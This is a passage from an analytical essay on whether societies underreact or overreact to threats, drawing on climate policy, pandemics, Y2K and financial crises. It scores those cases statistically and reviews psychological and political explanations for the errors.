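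Popular predictions have a much worse record. In December 2009 Al Gore, the former US vice-president, told the Copenhagen climate summit that there was a 75 per cent chance the Arctic could lose all its ice in some summer months within five to seven years. The scientist he credited disowned the figure. Peter Wadhams, an ice specialist at Cambridge, predicted in 2012 that summer ice would be gone by 2015 or 2016. In September 2025 more than 4 million square kilometres remained. A few scientists and magazines also raised a false alarm about global cooling in the 1970s, which critics of climate science cite, but most research at the time predicted warming. Thomas Peterson and colleagues reviewed papers from 1965 to 1979 and found 7 that predicted cooling and 44 that predicted warming.

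Some supposedly failed climate forecasts are misquotations. In 1989 a UN official, Noel Brown, said that rising seas could wipe out entire nations if people didn't reverse the warming trend by 2000. The date was his deadline for action, but sceptics often repeat the statement as a forecast that the nations would be under water by then.

### Pledges and emissions

In the Paris Agreement, countries promised to hold warming well below 2 °C and to try for 1.5 °C. Each country sets its own pledge, and UNEP's annual *Emissions Gap Report* compares the pledges with what those goals require. The latest report came out on 21 October 2026. The table gives the cuts in global emissions from 2025 levels, using the summary reposted as Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

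| | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges, if countries carry them out in full | 5–8 per cent | 11–15 per cent |
| Two-in-three chance of peaking no higher than 1.9 °C | 11 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Peaking at 1.7–1.8 °C, then returning to 1.5 °C by 2100 | 18 per cent | 45 per cent |

Global greenhouse gas emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, about the same as in 2024. They grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 and 0.8 per cent a year after that, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion. UNEP expects warming of 2.6 °C by 2100 if countries keep their pledges and 2.8 °C on current policies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action*.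 These projections can change by a few tenths of a degree between editions, partly because UNEP changes its methods.

The size of the gap depends on the benchmark. The most ambitious pledges would leave emissions in 2035 about 16 billion tonnes above the 1.5 °C path. Against the path UNEP used a year earlier, the gap would have been 25 billion. It shrank because UNEP replaced a path that keeps warming within about 0.1 °C of the limit with one that exceeds the limit for decades. In 2025 UNEP still said that staying below 1.5 °C was technically possible, though the odds were slim. Its September 2026 report was the first in which it called this impossible, according to Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union.

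Delay also makes the remaining task harder. In 2019 the world could have followed a path close to 1.5 °C by cutting emissions by 5 per cent a year until 2030. The new path, with its higher peak, requires cuts of 5.7 per cent a year until 2035, plus the removal of about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century. UNEP is unsure whether that much removal is possible.

### Would more have been worth the cost?

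If governments' pledges fall short of their own goals, that alone doesn't prove underreaction, because the goals could have been too strict. Economists compare the cost of cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide with the harm the tonne would do, called the social cost of carbon. A cut is worth making if it costs less than that harm.

The economist William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2018, has made the best-known case for gradual action. He argues that future people will probably be richer, that money invested elsewhere earns a return, and that scrapping power stations early is wasteful. He therefore recommends that governments start with a modest carbon tax and raise it steadily. In the 2016 version of his model, the best policy let the world warm by about 3.5 °C by 2100. Lint Barrage and Nordhaus lowered this to below 3 °C in the 2023 version, with a carbon price of about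 $50 a tonne.

Nicholas Stern, who reviewed the subject for the British government in 2006, concluded that strong early action would cost about 1 per cent of world output a year and that doing nothing would cost at least 5 per cent. Much of his disagreement with Nordhaus comes from the discount rate, the percentage by which each year of delay reduces the weight of a future loss. At Stern's rate of 1.4 per cent, preventing $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth about $250 today. At 4.25 per cent, roughly what Nordhaus used in his 2016 model, it is worth about $16. Moritz Drupp and colleagues asked some 200 economists who study discounting for their preferred rate, and the median answer was 2 per cent, which gives about $140.

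Other critics think the calculation leaves out the main danger. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued that a small chance of catastrophic warming could outweigh everything else. Robert Pindyck of MIT wrote that the formulas linking temperature to economic damage had almost no basis in evidence. That criticism also applies to alarming estimates. In 2024 researchers in Potsdam reported in *Nature* that climate change would cut world income by 19 per cent by mid-century. Other researchers then found that faulty data for Uzbekistan had greatly enlarged the projected losses for 2100, and the paper was withdrawn in December 2025.

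The Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg, in *False Alarm* (2020), accepts that warming is real but argues that rapid emissions cuts would cost more than the damage they prevent. He would rather spend on research into cheap clean energy. His argument is strongest against expensive measures, and the case that people underreact doesn't depend on those. In 2022 the IPCC estimated that options costing no more than $100 a tonne could cut emissions by at least half of their 2019 level by 2030, and that more than half of this potential would cost under $20 a tonne. More than a quarter of the world's emissions could therefore be cut at less than half of Nordhaus's price. Current pledges would cut emissions by 5 to 8 per cent by 2030. Estimates like the IPCC's tend to miss practical obstacles, but even if half of the cheap cuts were unavailable, the rest would still exceed the pledges.

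The world has underreacted to climate change by the standard of Nordhaus, the most prominent gradualist. Gradual action was supposed to start early, and he was recommending a small carbon tax by the early 1990s. Finland introduced one in 1990 and a few northern European countries followed, but most large emitters did not. When he won the Nobel prize, he said that policy was lagging miles behind the science. A defender of current policy might note that 2.8 °C is close to the warming his model recommends, but clean energy has become cheaper than he once assumed, so the best policy now includes larger emissions cuts.

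That verdict applies to the world as a whole. A country that cuts its emissions bears the full cost and receives only a share of the benefit, so a government that counts only its own citizens would cut much less. Anyone who judges national policies has to decide whether to count harm to foreigners.

### The price of solar panels

Economic models overstated the cost of climate action partly because they underestimated how fast solar power would become cheaper. Rupert Way and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of solar costs for 2010 to 2020 from the kind of model that the IPCC relies on. The average projection was a fall of 2.6 per cent a year, and none exceeded 6 per cent. Costs actually fell by 15 per cent a year. Over ten years, the average projected rate would cut costs by 23 per cent, and the actual rate would cut them by about 80 per cent.

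Forecasters also underestimated how much solar and wind power people would build. According to UNEP's summary, both have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts, while fossil fuels have grown more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago.

Some clean technologies did worse than expected. In 2009 the International Energy Agency set out a plan for 100 carbon capture projects by 2020, but only about a quarter of that number were running by then. Nuclear plants in Europe and America have repeatedly cost more than planned. These errors don't cancel out the underestimates of other technologies, because buyers can choose whichever clean technology turns out to be cheap. Misjudging the technology they choose by a factor of four matters more than misjudging technologies that few people buy.

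The solar error also makes it harder to judge early subsidies. In the 2000s Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity for 20 years, at a cost of hundreds of euros per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. Judged by those tonnes alone, this was an overreaction. But the guaranteed demand helped manufacturers, soon mostly in China, learn to make panels cheaply. In the formula for the action threshold, the cost *C* is fixed, but here early action lowered the cost of later action for everybody. It is arguable whether German officials could have known this at the time, but they had some reason to expect it, because panels had been getting cheaper as production grew since the 1970s.

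### Why governments under- and overreact

Peters, Jordan and Tosun (2017), in *Over-reaction and under-reaction in climate policy*, trace disproportionate climate policy to how government bodies handle the threat. Most harm from today's emissions will come decades from now, and it is hard to blame a particular flood on them, so a proportionate measure can look excessive to voters. Officials have no close precedent and fall back on routines built for other problems. Many ministries and interest groups must agree, and each has some power to block a measure. The authors conclude that governments are more likely to do too little than too much about emissions.

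They also predict that doing too little about emissions now may later lead governments to overreact with adaptation measures, such as sea walls, that limit the damage. Storms and floods create sudden demand for these projects, which are visible to voters and bring budgets to local officials. So far there is little sign of such overreaction globally. UNEP estimated in 2025 that developing countries will need at least $310 billion a year for adaptation by 2035, and they received $26 billion in international public finance in 2023. The comparison leaves out their own spending, but the gap is very large.

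Jordan's earlier article with Maor and Tosun puts more weight on deliberate choice. Maor and colleagues expect governments to overreact when strict rules would help domestic industries, when the public demands action, after a dramatic event, or when leaders want to be seen as leading the way. They expect underreaction where emissions cuts would hurt important industries, as in Poland, which has tried to weaken European climate policy to protect its economy. Those industries can help bring this about by lobbying.

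These articles offer hypotheses with examples, and some of the examples are weak. Peters and colleagues write that governments acted on CFCs only after the ozone hole appeared, but several had banned them in spray cans years earlier. Maor and colleagues suggest that Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, which set a target of an 80 per cent cut by 2050, could be an overreaction because Britain went further than other European countries. But if most countries are doing too little, one that goes further may be about right. Their example of Germany closing its nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident is better, because the closures were a strong response to a small risk at home and removed a large source of low-carbon electricity.

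### Scores

The table scores forecasts and policies in separate rows, because the people who made them were different and their errors mostly were too.

| Part of the problem | Forecast of harm | Timing of response | Scale of response | Who erred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature, projections from 1970 to 2001 | About right | Not scored | Not scored | Few |
| Global temperature since 2015 | About right or slightly too low | Not scored | Not scored | Unclear |
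| Sea ice and sea level | Too low for ice sheets and, until about 2007, for Arctic ice; mixed for total sea level | Not scored | Not scored | Modellers and the IPCC |
| Emissions by 2100 | Too high where researchers treated RCP8.5 as the expected future | Not scored | Not scored | Researchers and journalists |
| Cutting emissions, 1990–2015 | Harm about right; cost of solar power too high | Decades late in most countries | Too small | Governments of most large emitters; energy modellers |
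| Cutting emissions since 2015 | Harm about right | Late | Too small overall, with some measures poor value | Governments |
| Adaptation in poorer countries | Varies by hazard | Late | Too small | Mainly donor governments |

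## Whether underreaction dominates across the cases

Climate change leans most clearly toward underreaction, and Y2K is the strongest candidate for overreaction. Whether the errors lean one way overall depends on how one counts the cases. Each column of the table below shows the direction of each case's main error, which takes some judgement because several cases went both ways. The Covid-19 entries describe Britain's first wave. Ozone counts as late because of the lapse in the early 1980s, although the first bans on CFCs in spray cans were prompt. Y2K counts as late because of its slow start, but its other two entries describe the late 1990s, when spending peaked.

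| Case | Size of harm forecast | Timing | Scale of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | Too high | No clear error | Too large |
| H1N1, 2009 | Too high | Mixed | Too large |
| Ebola, 2014 | Too low, then too high | Late | Too small, then too large |
| Covid-19 in the UK | Too low | Late | Too small |
| Ebola, 2026 | Too early to score | Late | Too small so far |
| Ozone depletion | Too low | Late | Too small |
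| Y2K | Too high | Late | Too large |
| Financial contagion | Too low | Late | Too small |
| Climate change | About right | Late | Too small |

The five outbreaks can count as five cases or as one. They are not independent tests of how societies respond to threats, because much the same agencies handled them, often with the last outbreak in mind. If they count as one case, it can take the more common direction on each measure. By that rule, forecasts were too high (two outbreaks against one), responses were late (three against none), and the scale of response showed no lean either way (two against two).

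### The sign test

A sign test gives the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed if errors were equally likely to fall either way. It ignores cases with no clear direction. With the pandemics counted as one case, timing errors are the only ones that all went the same way, with all five cases late. The chance of that is 1/32. Five early cases would be equally lopsided, so the two-sided probability is 2/32, or about 0.06. If only four of the five cases had been late, there would be five ways to get four late cases and one way to get five, which gives 6/32, or 0.375 when doubled. Researchers conventionally look for a probability below 0.05, so five cases can't pass the test however they split.

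The other columns fall far short of the threshold. Forecasts split two against two, and scale splits three too small against one too large, which has a probability of 0.63. Counting each outbreak separately leaves forecasts tied at three each and moves scale to five against three (0.73). Timing becomes seven late and none early, which would pass the threshold with a probability of about 0.02. But that result depends on treating Ebola in 2014, Covid-19 and Ebola in 2026 as independent, and the 2026 outbreak isn't over.

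Picking the most striking of three columns also exaggerates the evidence. If the direction of errors were random and the columns were independent, with five scored cases each, there would be about an 18 per cent chance that all five cases in at least one column went the same way.

Five cases can't show that there is no lean, either. Suppose that 70 per cent of errors really are underreactions. All five cases would then fall that way only 17 per cent of the time (0.7 to the power of 5). A researcher who wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a lean of that size needs

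*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.46) / 0.2]² ≈ 47

independent cases. Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a two-sided 0.05 test and for 80 per cent power. The figures 0.5 and 0.46 measure how much a single case varies when the true rate is 50 and 70 per cent, and 0.2 is the gap between those rates. A simpler approximation from 1987, which *signtest*, a function for the statistics language R, uses, gives 50. These are cases with a clear direction. In the table above, a third of the forecasts have none, and at that rate the researcher would have to collect about 70.

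The timing result is still some evidence of underreaction, since five late responses out of five are about five times as likely if 70 per cent of responses are late as if half are. But using half as the baseline overstates that evidence. Governments need time to meet, draft and buy things, so even an unbiased one would be a little late nearly every time. It is also hard to recognise a response as too early, since one that began on thin evidence looks far-sighted if the threat turns out to be real.

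### Changing the scores

Y2K is the case most open to argument. The European Environment Agency named it as a possible needless precaution to examine later, according to edie's trade-press article *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. A sceptic could argue that even the timing was too early, because most small firms could have waited for faults to appear. A defender would say the forecasts and spending were about right and only the start was late.

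The next table shows how these changes, and dropping each case in turn, affect the counts. The pandemics count as one case except in the last row.

| Change | Forecasts too low : too high | Responses late : early | Responses too small : too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 : 2 | 5 : 0 | 3 : 1 |
| Y2K scored as overreaction throughout | 2 : 2 | 4 : 1 | 3 : 1 |
| Y2K forecasts and spending scored as about right | 2 : 1 | 5 : 0 | 3 : 0 |
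| Y2K dropped | 2 : 1 | 4 : 0 | 3 : 0 |
| Pandemics dropped | 2 : 1 | 4 : 0 | 3 : 1 |
| Ozone dropped | 1 : 2 | 4 : 0 | 2 : 1 |
| Financial contagion dropped | 1 : 2 | 4 : 0 | 2 : 1 |
| Climate change dropped | 2 : 2 | 4 : 0 | 2 : 1 |
| Each outbreak counted separately | 3 : 3 | 7 : 0 | 5 : 3 |

The forecast column changes direction depending on which case is left out, so it doesn't support a general lean. The scale column always leans toward responses that were too small, but one more overreaction would make several of its rows even. The timing column gives the strongest support, but its probability rises from 0.06 to 0.125 if any one case is left out or if ozone counts as prompt because of the spray-can bans. It rises to 0.375 if the sceptic is right about Y2K.

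### Counting errors and adding up damage

Counting errors treats them all as equal, but their costs differ greatly. Hansen and Tickner quote figures showing that the 1957 influenza pandemic cost the United States $7 billion in deaths, illness and lost work. Doctors had given only about a quarter of the vaccine doses before the main outbreaks. The 1976 vaccination programme, which proved needless, cost $135 million, so a pandemic like that of 1957 costs as much as about 52 needless programmes. A country that ran 20 of them and prevented one such pandemic would have overreacted far more often than not, but it would have saved much more than it spent. If the vaccine prevented only half the damage, the country would break even at about 26 programmes.

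Weighting the five cases by loss shifts the balance strongly toward underreaction. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2013 that estimates of the output lost to the financial crisis ran from a few trillion dollars to more than $10 trillion. If tighter limits on borrowing had prevented a tenth of a $5 trillion loss, the savings would match the highest estimate of worldwide spending on Y2K. WHO has estimated that Covid-19 led to about 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, roughly 50 times the toll of the 2009 flu in its first year. Nobody knows how many of those deaths a prompt response everywhere would have prevented, but even a small share would far exceed the harm done by the 1976 vaccine.

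Climate change is harder to assess because most of the damage from past emissions is still to come. Losses from climate disasters averaged $217 billion a year between 2014 and 2023 (Galanis et al., 2026), but storms and floods would have happened without warming too. If warming caused a quarter of the losses, that would be about $540 billion over the decade, again close to the highest estimate for Y2K. Earlier cuts in emissions would have prevented only some of those losses.

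Adding up damage has its own bias, however, because a missed threat can do its full damage, while a needless precaution usually wastes only the money spent on it. Suppose there are 100 threats, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of 50 and each preventable for 1. Prevention is worthwhile only when the risk is above a threshold of 2 per cent, so the right policy is to ignore them all. On average one happens and causes a loss of 50, whereas preventing all of them would have cost 100. A historian would find one large disaster with a recorded warning and no overreactions, and might conclude that the society was complacent, although its policy was correct. So the losses in finance, pandemics and climate support the claim of underreaction only because, in each case, the evidence at the time already put the risk above the threshold.

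A few large overreactions could also change the total. The five cases include no wars or terrorist attacks, and in 2014 the Congressional Research Service estimated that wars since the attacks of September 2001 had cost the United States $1.6 trillion. If half of that was excessive, the excess was more than all the money spent on Y2K. The sums above also omit the costs of long school closures during Covid-19. Because the losses are so uneven, the total depends on a handful of entries and is less stable than the count.

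### Lateness, low forecasts and too little worry

Of the three claims behind the view that societies underreact, the claim that they respond late holds up best. The cases lean toward lateness under every change of scoring, and some of the delays were too long to blame on ordinary procedure. Meetings and purchasing can explain a few weeks, but not the years that regulators let the credit boom run or the decade in which software makers kept writing two-digit years after the fault was well known. The Covid-19 delay lasted only weeks, but the Swedish and British inquiries both faulted it.

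The claim that forecasts of harm are too low has much weaker support. When each outbreak is counted separately, forecasts were too low in three cases and too high in three. This split doesn't prove balance, because even if 70 per cent of such forecasts were too low, a sample of six would contain three or fewer low ones about a quarter of the time. But these cases give no more support to the view that official forecasts of new dangers run low than to the view that they run high.

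The weakest claim is that the public worries too little. The table has no column for it because researchers measured worry differently in each case, or not at all. The available evidence is mixed. In the spring of 2020 the British public overestimated how deadly Covid-19 was and underestimated how many people would catch it. In the 1970s many American shoppers gave up spray cans before their government banned CFCs in them. Governments were sometimes slower to act than the public, so a late government response doesn't show that the public was unworried.

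### Studies across many fields

No published study seems to have coded warnings, responses and outcomes across several fields in a way that would settle the question. The largest collections contain only disasters. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) describes a review of more than 500 industrial, environmental and technological accidents, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The reviewers found that organisations had suppressed signs of danger, and identified more than 30 recurring causes, such as managers who discouraged bad news. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had data showing that cold weather increased damage to its seals, but managers launched at 2 °C. These cases are good evidence of how organisations miss warnings but, like the European Environment Agency's histories, they can't show how often this happens.

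*Political Institutions, Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and Policy Disasters* (2021) combines data on financial crises, natural disasters and technological disasters in 70 countries over 60 years. It finds greater risk where information flows poorly through government and where more actors can block a decision. This comparison can show which governments have more disasters, but not whether those with fewer avoided them by spending too much on prevention.

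Another test is whether governments respond to new evidence at all. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) covers 85 countries that had reported their progress in reducing disaster risk on a scale from 1 to 5. It compares the change in each country's score between 2007–11 and 2011–15 with the number and severity of floods, storms and other hazards in the first period, relative to that country's 30-year average. Most countries reported some improvement, but those that had suffered more than usual did not improve more, and if anything improved slightly less. The result held for deaths, people affected and economic losses.

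That may be underreaction, but one bad period is weak evidence that a country's long-term risk has risen, so a government that already knew its risks might be right to change little. The governments also scored themselves, and a disaster may make officials more honest about their weaknesses, which would hide some real progress.

The best sample comes from a study of a different question, whether Europe or the United States regulated risks more strictly. In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) objected that earlier researchers had compared a few prominent cases. They gathered 403 published lists of risks from 252 sources, merged the duplicates into 2,878 distinct risks, and drew 100 at random. They then scored how strict European rules were relative to American ones on each risk for every year from 1970 to 2004. On average, they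 found no significant difference. Europe became modestly more cautious after about 1990, but the most common pattern across risks was no change in which side was stricter.

Comparing the two sides can't reveal underreaction, because both could be too lax or too strict together. Where they differed on the same risk, at least one was probably wrong, unless the danger or the public's priorities also differed, but the comparison doesn't show which side was wrong. Most of the lists came from academic research on how people perceive risk, so dangers that nobody had studied are missing. Still, the cases weren't chosen for their fame or outcome, and researchers could score the sample again against the action threshold for each risk. Building the list took a full-time researcher and six part-time assistants about a year, and classifying the risks and scoring the sample took two more people another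 year. Judging what officials could have known about each risk would take longer and cause more disagreement. But even if a third of the 100 risks had no clear direction, about 67 would remain, well above the 47 needed for the sign test.

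## Why some warnings get too little response and others too much

Britain bought too much flu vaccine in 2009 and locked down too late in 2020. A general tendency toward complacency or panic can't explain both errors. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have proposed several narrower causes, each of which fits some cases well but leaves others unexplained.

### Growth that looks like a straight line

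In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index for successive years, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be several years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five years on the index would be about 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the right figure. Explaining exponential growth first didn't help.

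In an epidemic, this mistake quickly leads to large underestimates. If cases rise from 100 to 400 in a week, someone who adds another 300 each week will expect 1,300 cases at the end of the fourth week, but if cases keep quadrupling there will be 25,600. In three studies in the spring of 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans saw the growth of coronavirus cases as roughly linear. Here an explanation did help, as people who had been warned about the error estimated growth better and supported social distancing more.

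The tendency to project growth in a straight line explains well why the British public expected so few infections in 2020. It explains less well why experts, who know how epidemics grow, also made early forecasts that were too low. It can't explain underreaction to ozone depletion or climate change, because those dangers built up so gradually that a straight line was a decent guide for a decade or more. The Ebola forecasters of 2014 made the opposite mistake, because their forecasts had cases still doubling after growth had slowed.

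### Dangers nobody has lived through

Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev (2004) gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles. Half read a description of the odds. The others learned the odds by pressing two buttons as often as they liked before choosing, and each press produced a sample outcome. One choice was between losing 3 for certain and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the odds, 36 per cent took the gamble, against 72 per cent of those who learned from experience.

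The students who sampled typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in all. A student who pressed the risky button seven times had a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the loss. Officials are in a similar position, because a disaster with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has about a 74 per cent chance of not happening during a 30-year career.

Inexperience seems to have contributed to some weak responses. Bankers and regulators in 2005 had never seen a large nationwide fall in American house prices, and doctors in 2014 had seen only small Ebola outbreaks. Experience seems to have helped Taiwan and South Korea move quickly against Covid-19. Taiwan had suffered from SARS in 2003, and South Korea had an outbreak of a related virus in 2015. Those outbreaks had also led both to improve their laws and laboratories, so memory was only part of their advantage.

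People sometimes respond strongly to threats they have never experienced. Nobody had lived through a change of century with computers, and most officials in 1976 were too young to remember the 1918 flu, but both threats drew large responses. In the experiment, students who read about the rare loss gave it far more weight than those who had to discover it. This suggests that a danger experts describe vividly and repeatedly may get more weight than it deserves, even if nobody has experienced it.

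### Voters who reward relief

Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared each county's votes in American presidential elections with federal spending on natural disasters there. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for money spent preparing for one. Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. In the two decades to 2004, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and about $200 million a year on preparedness.

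Preparedness would still have paid for itself if its true benefit were a tenth of the estimated $15 for each $1 spent. But the estimate is an average over past projects, and officials may have funded the best ones first, so another billion dollars might have prevented less damage per dollar than the average. The estimate also comes from comparing counties that chose to prepare with counties that didn't, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

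This incentive helps explain why countries were still badly prepared for a severe pandemic in 2009 and again in 2020. It explains less about cases in which voters played little part. Firms paid for most Y2K repairs, and the IMF, which faces no voters, praised banks that were about to fail. The incentive also fits poorly with President Ford's decision to launch a huge preparation programme in an election year, since he must have expected voters to notice it.

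### People who profit from the hazard

In 1969 an executive at the American tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". Keeping the question open would give regulators and smokers a reason to wait, so the company didn't have to prove that smoking was safe. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, traces how a small group of American scientists used similar arguments on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming.

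Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruit reputable scientists, media experts and politicians in advance, then send them to the press as soon as somebody links a product to a hazard, whether or not the hazard is real. Hansen and Tickner think this may be one reason they found so many complaints about needless regulation and so few that held up. They also note that people with a stake in a technology often carry out its risk assessments, and that assessors usually treat dangers they haven't identified as posing zero risk.

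The best evidence that a company encouraged public doubt it did not share concerns the oil company Exxon. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes reported in *Science* in 2023 that 63 to 83 per cent of the warming projections Exxon's own scientists made from 1977 to 2003 proved accurate. In public, the company stressed how uncertain such projections were.

Industry-funded doubt is a good explanation for underreaction to climate change and, in the early 1980s, to the danger of CFCs. It doesn't explain the slow response in the first months of Covid-19 or Ebola, when no industry stood to gain from the spread of a virus. Banks lobbied against regulation before 2007, but most officials already believed that the system was safe. Money can also encourage overreaction, as when suppliers used the Y2K bug to urge firms to replace equipment that had never contained a clock. A financial motive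 also doesn't make an argument wrong. The makers of diet drinks had every reason to dispute the rat studies of saccharin, and they turned out to be right that the results didn't apply to people.

### Dread and repetition

In the late 1970s Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, put nuclear power first, while experts on risk put it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the League's members ranked them 22nd. Slovic found that experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths, and that other people cared more about whether a danger was dreaded, uncontrollable, unfamiliar or able to kill many people at once.

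These concerns have some basis, because past deaths are a poor guide to the danger of a technology whose worst accident hasn't happened yet. But people who act on dread can hurt themselves. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 more road deaths over the next year.

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein (1999) described how fears of this kind spread. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. So when one person talks about a danger, others find it more plausible and repeat it, making it come to mind more easily. Some people join in only because they don't want to seem callous. Kuran and Sunstein called this an availability cascade, and called the activists, journalists and officials who start one "availability entrepreneurs".

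Even people who reason carefully can all reach the same wrong conclusion when they learn from each other's statements. Suppose each person has private evidence about a hazard that is right two times in three. If the first two people to speak both say "dangerous", their statements favour danger by 2 × 2 = 4 to 1. A third person whose own evidence points to safety lowers those odds only to 2 to 1, so she also says "dangerous", as does everyone after her. Hundreds of people may then agree based on only two pieces of evidence. When the first two agree, they are both wrong one time in five.

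Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside buried chemical waste. Residents' fears became national news in 1978, the government moved hundreds of families, and in 1980 Congress created a national programme to clean up waste sites. Kuran and Sunstein thought the evidence of harm was too weak to justify this response, but Hansen and Tickner's audit lists Love Canal as a real risk. A cascade can form around a true warning as easily as a false one, so it is little evidence of whether the warning is right.

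Dread plausibly explains Germany's closure of its nuclear plants and some British parents' refusal of the measles vaccine. It explains the Y2K response less well, since few people dread a payroll error, and that cascade of alarm spread mostly among company boards and auditors. A cascade can also spread reassurance. Before 2007, regulators and investors took comfort from one another's calm, and economists who disagreed risked looking foolish.

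### Officials who fear blame

In March 1976 the flu experts Ford had summoned voted unanimously for mass vaccination. Many scientists at the meeting thought it was "better to be safe than sorry", and some felt Ford had already decided. He later said, "I would rather be ahead of the curve than behind it." British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, and four had only minor symptoms. American tests on monkeys also suggested a mild disease. According to Hansen and Tickner, the programme's scientists knew of the British results and carried on.

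One common explanation for overreaction is that officials fear blame for a disaster more than blame for waste. Whether this makes them overreact depends on how the blame compares with the harm. Suppose an official expects five times as much blame for a missed disaster as for a needless precaution. If she considers only blame, she will act when the chance of disaster is above one in six.

A minister can lose her job only once, so the blame she faces doesn't grow in line with the death toll. The right threshold for acting is a 33 per cent probability if a threat would cost three times as much as preventing it, and 2 per cent if it would cost 50 times as much. She acts too readily on the first threat and waits far too long on the second. If this is right, blame should produce overreaction to moderate threats and underreaction to the very largest ones.

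The closure of European airspace in 2010 fits the first half of that prediction. One airliner crash would have ended officials' careers, while airlines and passengers paid for the closure. The slow response to COVID-19 in February 2020 fits the second half, although ignorance and wishful thinking would also explain it.

Agencies also have reasons to keep quiet. Hansen and Tickner summarise a 1987 argument by David Ozonoff and Leslie Boden about public health agencies. An agency that admits a danger must then act on it, and people may ask why it didn't act sooner. The remedy often conflicts with other interests, such as economic growth, and the affected industry may accuse the agency of causing hysteria. The agency faces these problems as soon as it speaks, whereas the consequences of silence come later, if at all.

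### Forecasts that leave out the response

People who predict a disaster often describe what would happen if nobody reacted, but then people do react. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Stefan Schubert (2016) called the tendency to predict that people will walk into a catastrophe without trying to stop it sleepwalk bias. One cause is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. The other is that people confuse predictions, which describe what they expect to happen, with warnings, which describe what will happen unless somebody acts. Forecasters also have a reason to blur the two, because everybody knows that some action will be taken, which makes a warning less persuasive than a prediction of doom.

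The 2014 Ebola forecasts are the clearest example here of sleepwalk bias, because most of the models left out people's growing caution. The bias also fits the analysts who doubted that firms and poorer countries could repair their computers in time, and the modellers who assumed that solar panels would stay expensive.

Schubert's evidence was a short list of examples, including Karl Marx's prediction that ruling classes would fail to prevent revolution. A commenter answered with counterexamples, including the First World War, when diplomats had more than a month to avert disaster, and the financial crisis of 2008. Another pointed out that settling the matter would require a representative sample of predictions. Schubert replied that people do sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, but less often than others expect.

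He later added that sleepwalking is more likely when the catastrophe arrives too fast, people can't see it coming, it seems less pressing than other concerns, the actors are in conflict or hope that others will bear the burden, or the problem is harder to solve than they thought. He guessed that forecasters don't distinguish enough between such cases and easier ones, and so expect too little action on easy problems and too much on hard ones.

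### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Each of the causes so far leads to either underreaction or overreaction. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) proposes a single cause that can produce both. People usually know which way a piece of news should move their beliefs but are unsure how far. So they treat all news as somewhat closer to average strength than it is, and make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence.

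In the first experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, 500 people recruited online saw two decks of cards. The green deck might hold 55 per cent spades and the purple deck 45 per cent. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it, and participants estimated the probability that it came from each deck. With those decks, a spade should raise the probability of green from 50 to 55 per cent. The researchers varied the mix from nearly even decks, where a card gave almost no information about which deck it came from, to decks where a card indicated the right one about 95 per cent of the time.

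They measured the strength of a card by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the card is with one deck than with the other. Taking the natural logarithm of that ratio as the true strength, they found that the average participant behaved as if

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76.

People treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. They overreacted to cards that were less than 64 per cent reliable and underreacted to cards that were more reliable than that. Earlier researchers had missed the overreaction because none of the roughly 500 comparable tests covered by a 2019 survey used a single card less than 60 per cent reliable. That survey had concluded that underreaction was by far the more common error.

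Card decks are very different from epidemics, so the researchers also looked for the pattern in basketball. They asked 500 fans how a basket changed a team's chance of winning. The fans overreacted to first-quarter baskets, which matter little, and underreacted to fourth-quarter baskets, which matter a lot.

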